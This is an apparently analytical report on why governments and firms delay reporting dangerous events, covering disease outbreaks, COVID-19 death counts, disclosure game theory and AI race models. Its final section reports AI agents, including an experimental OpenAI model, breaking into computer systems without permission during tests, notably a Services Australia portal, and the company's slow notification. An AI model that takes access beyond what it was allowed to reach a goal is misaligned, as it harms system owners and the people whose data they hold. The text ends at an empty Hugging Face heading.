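Governments report late either because they cannot detect and confirm an event quickly or because they prefer not to tell others about it. Famous cover-ups show that some governments are unwilling to report, but not how common this is. Researchers have mostly studied this using data on infectious disease, because outbreaks are frequent, happen in every kind of country and leave dated records.

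### Unable or unwilling?

If governments report outbreaks late because they lack laboratories and trained staff, foreign donors can fix the problem by paying for both. Better laboratories would help an unwilling government detect outbreaks sooner, but wouldn't make it report them.

A researcher can try to separate the two explanations by checking whether most of the delay came before or after officials detected the outbreak, although a poor laboratory can slow confirmation after detection too. Researchers can also compare countries that have similar health systems but different amounts to lose from a report. If those with more to lose report later, inability cannot be the whole explanation.

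In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) systematically tested whether inability and unwillingness explain late reporting, using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that unwillingness delays reports, as well as inability. She concluded that better disease surveillance is critical but may not be enough, and that policy also has to reduce the economic and political harm states suffer when they report.

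Her result is the most direct statistical evidence that states delay on purpose, but any such study would share its limits. Researchers cannot observe a government's willingness to report, so they have to infer it from the country's circumstances, which may affect reporting in other ways. A country that depends on tourism, for instance, has more to lose from a report, but it also has more foreign visitors who may carry the disease home and reveal the outbreak. The dataset also contains only outbreaks that came to light.

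A rule change is another way to test whether incentives affect reporting, because it can alter them overnight while a country's laboratories stay the same. Until June 2007, the WHO could not alert its members to an outbreak without the affected country's consent. The revised International Health Regulations then allowed it to share information from unofficial sources if the danger was great enough and the country did not cooperate. In *Empowered by Information*, Ge (2025) counted the WHO's public outbreak bulletins before and after the change. The number rose for countries politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not for those distant from China or Russia. Ge argues that countries distant from the Western powers could expect border restrictions and little help, so they hid outbreaks until the WHO could expose them without their consent.

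This fits unwillingness better than inability, because the reform did not give those particular countries better doctors. But the reform also widened the range of events that states must report and required them to maintain surveillance. The WHO writes the bulletins itself, so their number could have risen partly because the WHO was freer to publish, even if governments were no more forthcoming.

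### Press freedom and the internet

McAlarnen and colleagues studied 318 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009 and counted the days from each outbreak's first record to its first public report. They assumed that an outbreak has a fixed probability *p* of becoming public each day, which makes the expected lag (1 − *p*)/*p* days. They estimated how *p* varied with press freedom, internet use, health spending, mobile phone subscriptions and whether the disease also infects animals.

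Press freedom and internet use were most strongly associated with shorter lags. The model's expected lag was more than a month in a country with no internet users and one day in a country where 75 percent of people were online. The daily chance of a public report was about 3 percent in the first country and 50 percent in the second. Countries with higher health spending had slightly longer lags, the opposite of what the inability explanation predicts. The researchers attribute this weak result largely to outbreaks in rich countries, such as West Nile virus in the United States.

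The estimated effect of internet use is probably too large. Internet use grew almost everywhere during those years, and the model has no term for the passage of time, so the estimate may include the effects of other things that improved in the same period, such as the WHO's monitoring. The lag also ends with the first public report, which need not come from the government. A free press can shorten the lag by publishing what officials are still hiding, which helps people at risk but doesn't make officials more willing to report.

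Averages like these are also a poor guide to deliberate concealment. The model's expected lag for China in 2003 was 13.3 days, but SARS had spread for almost three months before the health ministry announced its first figures that February.

Another study seems at first to contradict the finding on press freedom. In *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks … associated with country transparency?*, Tsai, Tseng and colleagues (2013) compared when the WHO and ProMED-mail, an unofficial alert service, published news of the same events, using 322 matched reports of avian flu and H1N1 influenza from 2003 to mid-2009. ProMED-mail published about four days earlier on average. The odds that it led by more than three days were roughly ten times higher in free countries than in unfree ones, and about five times higher in countries with very high human development than in those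 with medium or low development.

But a free country can have a long gap without having reported late. If newspapers in one country report an outbreak on day 2 and the WHO publishes the news on day 9, the gap is seven days. If neither publishes anything about an outbreak in another country until day 30, there is no gap, although people there waited far longer for a warning. Tsai and colleagues had predicted longer gaps in free countries, because journalists there can publish before officials finish their paperwork. The estimates are also very imprecise, and the plausible range for the tenfold difference runs from 1.7 to 65 times.

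Both studies conclude that news gets out sooner where the press is free, but neither shows that elected officials are more candid. The gap Tsai and colleagues found suggests that official channels in free countries can also be slow.

### Death counts during COVID-19

A government can also report on time and give false numbers. COVID-19 made it possible to check for this, because many countries count all deaths separately from deaths attributed to a particular disease. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above the number expected from earlier years. If it greatly exceeds the official COVID-19 toll, the government may have undercounted.

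Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared excess deaths with official COVID-19 deaths for each month from March 2020 to December 2021. Their more reliable sample covers 93 countries that published their total deaths. The gap between excess and official deaths was larger in autocracies, even though democracies officially reported somewhat more COVID-19 deaths, which had led some scholars to think that autocracies handled the pandemic better. After adjustment for the factors below, the gap was larger in the most autocratic countries than in the most democratic ones by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people per month. In a country of 50 million, that difference would be about 6,350 uncounted deaths a month.

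Even a government that conceals nothing can have a gap between excess mortality and reported Covid-19 deaths. Some people died of other causes because hospitals were full or because they were afraid to go to one. Social distancing nearly eliminated influenza, which lowered excess mortality. Countries that did little testing missed many infections. Neumayer and Plümper therefore adjusted for infection rates, age, vaccination, income, the strictness of lockdowns and the effectiveness of government. Adjusting for government effectiveness matters most here, because it is their attempt to account for governments that were unable to count deaths accurately.

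The result held for most measures of democracy tested. It was weaker in a larger sample of 158 countries that included the WHO's estimates for countries without complete death records. Those estimates are less useful for catching underreporting because the WHO used official COVID-19 deaths to produce them. A government that undercounted those deaths therefore also lowered its estimated excess mortality. Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths, which removed the best means of checking its COVID-19 figures.

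Neumayer and Plümper do not think they can prove intent in any country except Belarus, which never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day before August 18, 2021. They consider its figures plainly fabricated. Other governments could have understated deaths without inventing numbers, by counting only patients who died in a hospital or only those who had tested positive first. The published total would then be accurate under a definition that left out many victims.

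Annaka (2021), in *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases*, reached a similar conclusion with different data. He compared reported COVID-19 deaths in 108 countries up to December 2020 with an index of how much economic and social data each government normally publishes. A rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this index was associated with about 36 percent more reported deaths per million people. After he controlled for transparency and other factors, reported deaths did not clearly differ between democracies and autocracies.

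Openness is unlikely to cause deaths, so the more likely explanation is that secretive governments left deaths out. But the index dates from 2010, and a government may publish few statistics because it cannot collect them. Annaka adjusted for government effectiveness to reduce the second problem. He also adjusted for confirmed infections, but those counts came from the same governments whose honesty was in doubt.

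### What first digits can reveal

Other researchers have looked for signs of tampering in the numbers themselves. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, the first digit is 1 far more often than 9. According to Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*):

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share (rounded) | 30% | 18% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

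In an epidemic that doubles every week, the total number of cases takes seven days to grow from 100 to 200, and its first digit is 1 for that whole week. Growing from 900 to 1,000 takes only about one day. The full climb from 100 to 1,000 takes a little over 23 days, so the first digit is 1 about 30 percent of the time. People who invent numbers rarely reproduce this pattern, known as Benford's law, so auditors use it to decide which accounts to examine more closely.

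Balashov, Yan and Zhu (2021), in *Using the Newcomb–Benford law to study … COVID-19 reporting accuracy and its development*, applied the test to 185 countries in the first half of 2020. They measured how far the first digits of each country's figures strayed from the expected shares, using only the period when its epidemic was still growing. Countries that scored lower on an index of democracy, income, health spending and health coverage strayed further, but the researchers found no such relationship for the number of tests or recoveries. The deviation was larger for deaths than for infections.

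That last contrast is their best evidence of a motive. Incompetence should spoil all four kinds of data, whereas a government worried about its image would mainly alter the most damaging kinds. But their index combines democracy with wealth and health care, so they cannot tell unwillingness from inability. They treat the test as a first screening and avoid accusing individual countries.

Tests based on the law can miss false data as well as flag honest data. The law holds only when numbers range over several orders of magnitude. Counts from a small country, or one that contained the virus early, may never reach that range, so the country can fail the test with honest data. Neumayer and Plümper warn that daily death counts in most countries covered too narrow a range. Balashov and colleagues used cumulative totals and got similar results when they left out small countries and those with few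 cases or deaths, which partly answers this objection. The usual statistical test also depends heavily on sample size, and with enough data it will reject almost any real set of numbers.

A dishonest government can also pass a Benford's law test. The pattern survives when every number is multiplied by the same amount, so a ministry could halve each day's death count without disturbing it. A narrow definition of a COVID-19 death could have a similar effect. Comparing reported deaths with excess mortality would catch both, so it is the better test where a country has reliable records of all deaths.

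### Pressure inside the reporting chain

National statistics cannot show where in the reporting chain a warning stopped. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists from 19 countries and territories and interviewed 16 of them. These epidemiologists investigate outbreaks on the spot, near the start of the reporting chain. The table gives the share of them who thought each barrier had a high impact on reporting.

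| Barrier | High impact |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | 50% |
| Too few resources to detect outbreaks | 48% |
| Too few laboratory resources | 48% |
| Fear of punishment or blame | 43% |
| Fear of media exposure | 41% |
| Pressure not to report | 39% |
| Fear of economic damage | 36% |
| Lack of authority to report | 36% |

Shortages ranked first by a small margin. Interviewees also described how officials stop reports. One epidemiologist said a hospital had reported a chikungunya outbreak to provincial officials, who did not pass the news on, apparently because an unusual disease would have caused trouble for the head of the provincial hospital. Another investigated cholera in a town that refused to declare an outbreak because it depended on tourists. Some officials preferred to control an outbreak before reporting it. One said the letter to the WHO might go out after a week or two, although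 the health regulations allow only 24 hours once a state has assessed the event.

Only 20 percent of respondents thought that punishing people who fail to report had a high impact, while 71 percent thought training did. This fits China's experience after SARS, when punishment gave local officials another reason to fear bad news.

The survey measures opinions rather than delays, and the sample is small and self-selected. Only 14 of the 27 training programs and networks that the researchers contacted forwarded the invitation. Most respondents worked in lower-middle-income countries, and only eight worked in high-income countries. Most of those eight thought economic fears had no effect. Surveillance specialists may also be more inclined than their political superiors to blame a lack of staff.

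Tying officials' careers to a number can affect what they report. In a program that began in 2004, China gave each province ceilings for several categories of accidental death, and exceeding them would hurt officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that, in each category, many provinces reported totals just below the ceiling and very few reported totals just above it.

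Safer roads and mines would reduce deaths, but they would not make the totals stop just below a ceiling that Beijing had set. Officials might have stayed under the ceiling honestly by closing mines late in the year, but a similar explanation works less well for road deaths, which no official can control so precisely. More likely, officials left some deaths out or moved them to another category. The national government's attempt to save lives thus led officials to send it false figures, which it may have believed.

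### What happened to governments that reported

Governments that fear sanctions can point to well-known examples. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, neighboring countries immediately banned its food. Peru lost about $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work. After plague broke out in Surat, India, in 1994, other countries suspended flights to India and restricted its exports.

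The International Health Regulations of 1969 were already meant to contain outbreaks while limiting unwarranted restrictions on trade and travel. Countries' uneven compliance during the Peruvian and Indian outbreaks and a 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire led to a ten-year revision of the rules, according to *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note from the Geneva Graduate Institute.

South Africa's experience suggests that the new rules did not solve the problem. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and the country informed the WHO on November 24. Within days, Britain, the European Union, the United States and many others restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in sequencing viruses. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken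 before the announcement, which showed that it was already in Europe.

*Provoking Barriers*, an earlier article by Worsnop (2017), explains why promises of restraint do not reassure governments. Other states may sincerely promise not to overreact to an outbreak. But once the outbreak is public, each of them faces pressure to protect its own population, and the country that reported it cannot hold them to their promises. That country therefore has a reason to conceal the next outbreak, which leaves everyone less safe.

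A government may still report quickly after being punished for an earlier report. South Africa faced flight bans in December 2020 after announcing the Beta variant, yet it reported Omicron quickly. It had strong, independent scientists, and it had little to gain by waiting because laboratories elsewhere would probably have found the variant soon. Reports can also bring help, including vaccines, as Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) note in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, a study of meningitis in Africa. People remember Peru and India because their losses were large, but nobody keeps a list of reports that led to no losses.

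### The outbreaks missing from the data

Every study of reporting delays leaves out the outbreaks that a government hid successfully, so a country that hides outbreaks can appear more open than one that reports them late. For example, two countries might have ten outbreaks each. The first reports five after 2 days and five after 20, for an average of 11 days. The second reports five after 2 days and hides the other five, so its average in the study would be 2 days.

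If the governments that delay reports the most also hide the most outbreaks, the data understate how much unwillingness to report matters. We can't estimate by how much without a count of the hidden outbreaks. Measuring excess mortality partly avoids this problem, because a death usually enters the civil records even if officials give it the wrong cause. But it works only for events that kill enough people to raise deaths noticeably above the normal number.

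These results may not carry over to AI. An outbreak produces sick people whom doctors, relatives and journalists can see, which is probably why a free press shortens the delay. An AI system that exceeds its limits during a test may leave evidence only in its developer's records, which gives journalists much less to report. The developer is also usually a company, so a government's willingness to report matters only after the company has told it about the event. And the most advanced systems come from a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, which leaves too few countries for the statistical comparisons researchers have made for disease.

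## When does a government gain by reporting?

When there is too little data for statistics, a simple model can still show which gains and losses matter to a government, and how much each would have to change for reporting to be the better choice.

### A threshold for reporting

The inequality in the first section used a single figure, F, for the damage from discovery. This section splits F into S, the sanctions that follow a report (C in the earlier inequality), and X, the extra penalty if others find out that the government hid the event. H is again the help that a report brings, and p is the chance that someone exposes the concealment. A new term, G, is the extra damage the event does if no help comes.

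A government that reports loses S − H. A government that stays silent loses G for certain, and if someone exposes it, it also suffers the sanctions and the penalty. Its expected loss is therefore p(S + X) + G. It does better by reporting when:

p > (S − H − G)/(S + X)

Suppose that S = 100, H = 10, G = 15 and X = 60. The threshold is then 75/160, so the government reports only if it puts the chance of exposure above about 47 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real government.

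| Change | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75/160 | 0.47 |
| Help rises from 10 to 40 | 45/160 | 0.28 |
| The penalty for hiding doubles to 120 | 75/220 | 0.34 |
| Sanctions fall by half to 50 | 25/110 | 0.23 |

The changes in the table differ in size, so they do not rank the remedies. If each quantity changes by 30, more help lowers the threshold to 0.28, lower sanctions to 0.35 and a higher penalty to 0.39. Help lowers it most because a government that reports is sure to get help, whereas one that conceals faces the penalty only if someone exposes it. Lower sanctions have less effect than help because they also reduce what a government loses if it is exposed. If other states reduced sanctions by 30 only for governments that reported themselves, the threshold would fall to 0.28, as it does with more help.

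If the help and the damage it prevents are together worth more than the sanctions, the threshold falls below zero, and the government reports even if nobody else could find out about the event.

The chance of exposure depends partly on what others choose to do. In Ge's formal model of outbreak reporting, the WHO always learns of an outbreak but faces political backlash if it publishes without the country's consent. Countries with close foreign ties expect generous aid and mild restrictions, so they report. The most isolated countries expect harsh restrictions, but these would contain the disease so well that the WHO would publish anyway, so they gain nothing by concealing it. Countries in between conceal, because the foreign response would be too moderate for the WHO to accept the backlash. When the WHO gets more authority to publish, this middle group shrinks, starting with its most isolated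 members.

### Does silence give a government away?

So far, a silent government has been safe until someone finds evidence, but other states could treat the silence itself as evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, drawing this inference from silence would make everyone disclose. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) reviews the theory of such "persuasion games," in which sellers give buyers information they can verify.

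Suppose that every country has a safety score, that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that any country can prove its score at no cost. Other states treat each country according to the score they expect it to have. If all countries stay silent, the others assume a score of 50, so every country above 50 gains by publishing. The average among the silent countries is then 25, so every country above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the country with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unraveling. Once it is complete, other states can correctly infer that a silent country has the lowest score.

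Duke University's lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) give two assumptions behind this result: disclosure costs nothing, and everyone knows that the informed party always has the information. Neither assumption usually holds for governments.

Boyan Jovanovic studied the case in which disclosure itself does some harm. If publishing a score takes 10 points off it, a country with a score of 20 is left with 10, which is also the average for all countries below 20. Countries in the bottom fifth therefore stay silent, and those above them publish. For a government, reporting might expose a military secret or bring trade bans harsher than the event justifies.

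Ronald Dye studied the case in which others cannot tell whether the silent party knows anything. Suppose a quarter of countries do not know their own scores. Informed countries with scores below about 33 can then stay silent and pass for uninformed ones. Half of the silent countries do not know their scores, and other states cannot tell which half.

Dye's case is much closer to the reporting of dangerous events. On an ordinary day, almost every country reports nothing because nothing has happened. It has no good way to prove that, and a government that prefers not to look for dangerous events also reports nothing.

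People may also trust silence more than they should. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 212 students at New York University, who played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. If unraveling worked, players would report every number above 1, and their partners would guess 1 whenever they heard nothing.

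Players reported a 3 in 89 percent of cases but a 2 in only 41 percent. When players stayed silent, their number averaged about 1.6, but the average guess was 2.0, so players with a 2 lost nothing by hiding it. A second study with 120 people at Harvard gave similar results. When the researchers revealed the true number after each round, players moved toward full disclosure.

Intelligence agencies are more suspicious than students, as their response to the Soviet anthrax story showed, but they rarely find out quickly whether they judged correctly. A state that wrongly takes another's silence as good news may not learn of its mistake for decades, if at all.

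### Sanctions that encourage reports

*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) models three players: a country that may have an outbreak, its trading partners and the WHO. The country decides how much to spend on looking for disease and, if it finds an outbreak, whether to report it. After a report, the WHO chooses how much medical help to give and the trading partners choose their sanctions. The outbreak then either dies out or becomes an epidemic that kills people at home and abroad.

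*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011) describes outbreak reporting as a signaling game, meaning that others draw conclusions from what the informed player does. The informed player is the country, which alone knows how likely it was to have an outbreak, how hard it looked for one and what its tests found. It can prove a positive test result but not a negative one, because negative results are easy to fake.

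In the simplest version, the country reports if it would lose less from sanctions than it would save by getting help. Suppose that the country would lose 200 in an epidemic and that medical help cuts the chance of one from 50 percent to 20 percent. Help is worth 60, so the country stays silent if it expects to lose 100 from sanctions. The WHO cannot change this by threatening to withhold help from countries that report late, because it will want to contain any outbreak it knows about.

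But trading partners also know that tests miss some outbreaks, so they may restrict trade with a country that has reported nothing, in case it has an outbreak it has not detected or admitted. These preemptive sanctions, as Malani and Laxminarayan call them, encourage reporting, because a country is deterred only by the sanctions that a report would add to those it already faces. If existing restrictions already cost the country 50, a report adds only another 50, which is less than the 60 that help is worth. In the threshold model, the threshold falls from 0.47 to 0.35 if the country already faces restrictions that cost it 30 and full sanctions would replace them after a report or an exposure.

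Malani and Laxminarayan define a preemptive sanction as any sanction imposed before an animal disease reaches people. One of their examples is Vietnam's 2005 ban on poultry from 16 countries because of avian flu. Their definition also covers the 80 percent fall in American beef exports after the United States found mad cow disease in 2003, although nobody had caught it. That loss followed the announcement of an infected cow, and it would have discouraged further announcements. A preemptive sanction encourages reporting only if it also falls on countries that have reported nothing, including those with nothing to report.

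Better tests can discourage reporting. They make a positive result more believable, so trading partners respond to a report with heavier sanctions. They also make the absence of a report more reassuring, so partners relax their preemptive sanctions. Both changes increase the difference in sanctions between reporting and staying silent. Better tests also have benefits, because the WHO gives more help when an alarm is probably real, and fewer countries suffer sanctions over false alarms. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, either the harms or the benefits can be larger, and better tests could even increase deaths. They have no data on how often this happens.

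Rumors are less likely to discourage reports, because a government cannot withhold a rumor. When rumors become more reliable, partners impose heavier sanctions on a country that stays silent about a rumored outbreak. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows more generally that if informed parties are penalized for concealment, disclosure by one can encourage others to disclose. If disclosure itself harms the parties who make it, they tend to leave it to one another, and better outside information can even leave the audience worse off. A watchdog therefore helps most when those it catches are penalized for hiding something.

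Malani and Laxminarayan also found that audits could restart unraveling. Suppose the WHO offers audits that reliably show how likely a country is to have an outbreak. Safer countries accept, because their trading partners then relax preemptive sanctions. The partners become more suspicious of countries that refuse, so the safest of those ask for an audit too. Under some conditions, this repeats until only the riskiest country holds out, and the WHO can get all countries to report their test results.

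The model leaves out two things that could matter in practice. It treats the chance of an outbreak as fixed, but a country that expects generous help might take fewer precautions. It also covers only one encounter, so no one has a reason to protect their reputation for later ones.

### What a report tells a rival

Trading partners who read a disease report mostly want to avoid catching the disease, but a military rival may learn something useful from a report of an AI event. Let K be the damage done by capability information that a rival could get only from the report. The government's net loss from reporting rises to S + K − H. With K = 40, the threshold rises from 0.47 to 115/160, or 0.72. If K were above 85 (the sum of X, H and G), the government would stay silent even if it were certain that someone would expose the event.

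The result depends heavily on the assumption that only a report gives the rival this information. If exposure also gave it to the rival, silence would protect it less well, and the threshold would be 0.58.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain a similar problem with inspections. In their model, one state could secretly arm and another wants to prevent it. An agreement must give the second state a good enough chance of catching a violation, without revealing so much that this state would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. If the information that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses, there may be no level of openness that satisfies both requirements. Without this conflict, some agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat.

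Iraq, one of their cases, had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors therefore could never assure other countries that the programs had stopped, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. American officials had read Iraq's secrecy as a sign of guilt, as one might by applying Grossman and Milgrom's result. But Iraq saw disclosure as very dangerous even without active weapons programs, so its secrecy was poor evidence that it had them.

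Coe and Vaynman studied arms inspections rather than accident reports, but note that voluntary reports can also let a rival infer more than the sender intended. They expect this problem to be worse where the equipment is kept near other secrets, as on a military base, and milder where civilian firms run the sites and a free press covers them. By the same reasoning, K should be small for a failure in a commercial product and large for a failure in a secret weapons project.

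### Does it help if rivals know where they stand?

K can be a benefit. A state might want to reveal its capabilities to a rival, and the rival's knowledge might make both states more careful.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each chooses how much to spend on safety, and spending more slows it down. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it spent on safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both states. "Enmity" measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a state loses if its rival wins without a disaster.

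In a race where the smallest lead guarantees victory and both states know each other's capabilities, the leader's chance of avoiding a disaster is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes no risk, one that is 0.45 ahead accepts an even chance of disaster, and one that is barely ahead accepts near-certain disaster. Learning each other's position therefore makes states more cautious when they are far apart and more reckless when they are close.

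An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggested that a race between bitter enemies is more dangerous when they know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this holds only when a small lead nearly decides who wins. When luck plays a larger part, a race is safer if both states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

The historical cases fit the argument less well. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The episode shows that a false impression of a rival's strength can speed up an arms race, but not that American engineers neglected safety as a result.

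Other work suggests that a wide gap isn't always calming. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe modeled when states use a risky technology before learning to make it safe. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap in this model lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind chose unsafe development. A report that reveals a large lead could therefore frighten a rival into taking more risks. Whether a government should count K against reporting depends on how far apart the two sides are, how hostile they are and how much a small lead is worth.

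### Whose costs count?

The threshold assumes that whoever decides whether to report also knows about the event and bears the consequences. This was roughly true of the Politburo two days after the Chernobyl explosion, but not in the first hours, when the reports it received from the plant were false.

A more realistic model gives each person in the reporting chain a separate threshold. Suppose a provincial official would lose 100 by passing on bad news and 160 if superiors caught the official hiding it. Foreign help goes to the country as a whole, and the damage from an untreated event falls on other people, so H and G are both zero for the official. The official's threshold is 100/160, or about 0.63, compared with 0.47 for the national government. If both put the chance of exposure at 55 percent, the government would report the event if it knew, but the official would not pass on the news.

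More foreign help would lower the government's threshold in this example but would not change the official's. Foreign states can offer money and restraint to a national government, but they have little influence over who gets promoted in a province. The government can change the official's threshold, but heavier punishment will not work if it also applies to the event itself.

Malani and Laxminarayan list similar decisions within countries, such as schools reporting violence, cities reporting crime and companies reporting product defects. Each deals with an authority that can reward honesty and an uncoordinated public that can only stay away. The authority cannot promise that parents, tourists or customers won't overreact.

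News of an event can also get out when the people who know about it have different interests. The retired surgeon who exposed the SARS cover-up in Beijing had different priorities from his superiors. When more people know about an event and stand to gain by revealing it, p is higher for everyone who wants to hide it.

### What repeated dealings change

States that expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose from being caught hiding an event. Suppose that two governments exchange warnings worth 10 a year to each, and that either will end the exchange if it catches the other hiding an event. If a leader values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's, the future exchange is worth 90. Losing it would raise the penalty for being caught from 60 to 150, which lowers the threshold from 0.47 to 0.30. A leader who expects to leave office soon may value each year's benefit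 at only half of the previous year's. The future exchange is then worth 10, and the threshold falls only to 0.44.

Repetition can also restrain the states that receive reports, since a state that overreacts to one warning may not get the next. This works less well when many states respond at once, because each can leave the restraint to the others. Repetition also gives governments a new reason to stay silent. Jin and colleagues cite work by Michael Grubb on companies that withhold even good news because they fear that disclosing it now would make a later silence harder to explain. A government might likewise avoid reporting a near miss if others would then expect it to report every one.

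*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes restraint between two competing AI developers. Each chooses how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If the more advanced developer gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

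If the risk is low, both developers race. If it is high enough, both can keep holding back even when each learns of the other's progress only after a delay. At intermediate levels of risk, they can either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. The threat of a race if cheating is discovered can keep both at a safe pace, but only if the delay is short. The longer a developer can hide its internal models, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

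In that middle range, prompt incident reports could support restraint by revealing internal models sooner. But revealing that capability information also puts the reporting government at a disadvantage, so each side would want to receive such reports more than it wanted to send them. A government may accept the disadvantage if its rival reliably reports in return. It has much less reason to do so in a first exchange, before either side knows whether the other will reciprocate.

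## Have AI developers told governments promptly?

A government usually cannot warn other states about an AI incident until the company involved has reported it. In 2026 the public learned that agents built by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had entered computer systems without permission or acted on real government websites during tests. The companies were often slow to notice what their agents had done. Anthropic then told the police about one case within days, while OpenAI took about a month to tell the Australian government about another.

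### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, and early on June 19, Australian time, it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

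OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident for weeks. In July it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then searched its old records for other victims. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and that the security team had documented the Medicare incident by August 12.

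OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, using an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message during a daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began to validate the report on Monday and confirmed the weakness in the portal on Tuesday, September 15. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on September 23 (September 24 in Australia).

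| Interval | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| From that record to the email | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | September 10 to 19 | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | September 19 to 24 | 5 |

The public therefore waited 97 days, and for more than half of that time OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach. The security team may have found the incident before August 12, so OpenAI knew about it at least 29 days before Services Australia did.

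The Australian part of this timeline is known in detail because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament in November at a senator's request. They show that the government's reporting chain was slow too. Staff had little reason to treat a message about a "security vulnerability" as an emergency when it arrived in an inbox for public tip-offs. A call to the National Cyber Security Coordinator would probably have saved most of the nine days. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

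### OpenAI's reason for waiting

OpenAI apologized on September 28. It wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better." *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and give them regular updates. The company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

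Some delay for investigation is reasonable, because a company that has searched billions of runs has to work out which suspicious actions did damage. But Services Australia needed only four days to confirm the weakness once its staff had read the email. A short warning in August would have let the agency start checking a month earlier. Until it did, someone else could have found and used the same weakness.

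The wait also did not produce a complete account. In the September email, OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. But *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), in its account of OpenAI's later statement, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI could have sent an equally provisional report in August, since it waited at least 29 days and still sent one that it later had to correct.

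Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and called its use of a public inbox to do so "unacceptable," according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had notified the organizations and was giving them technical information to support their investigations. After the apology, Albanese said that the company had been very constructive and open since the breach came to light, Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports.

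Reporting the breach still had negative consequences for OpenAI. The government set up a taskforce, which was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, and the breach strengthened the case for an AI safety law that the government plans to introduce in 2027. But Albanese criticized how OpenAI reported the breach, not its decision to report it.

### Hugging Face: a quick announcement and a disputed report

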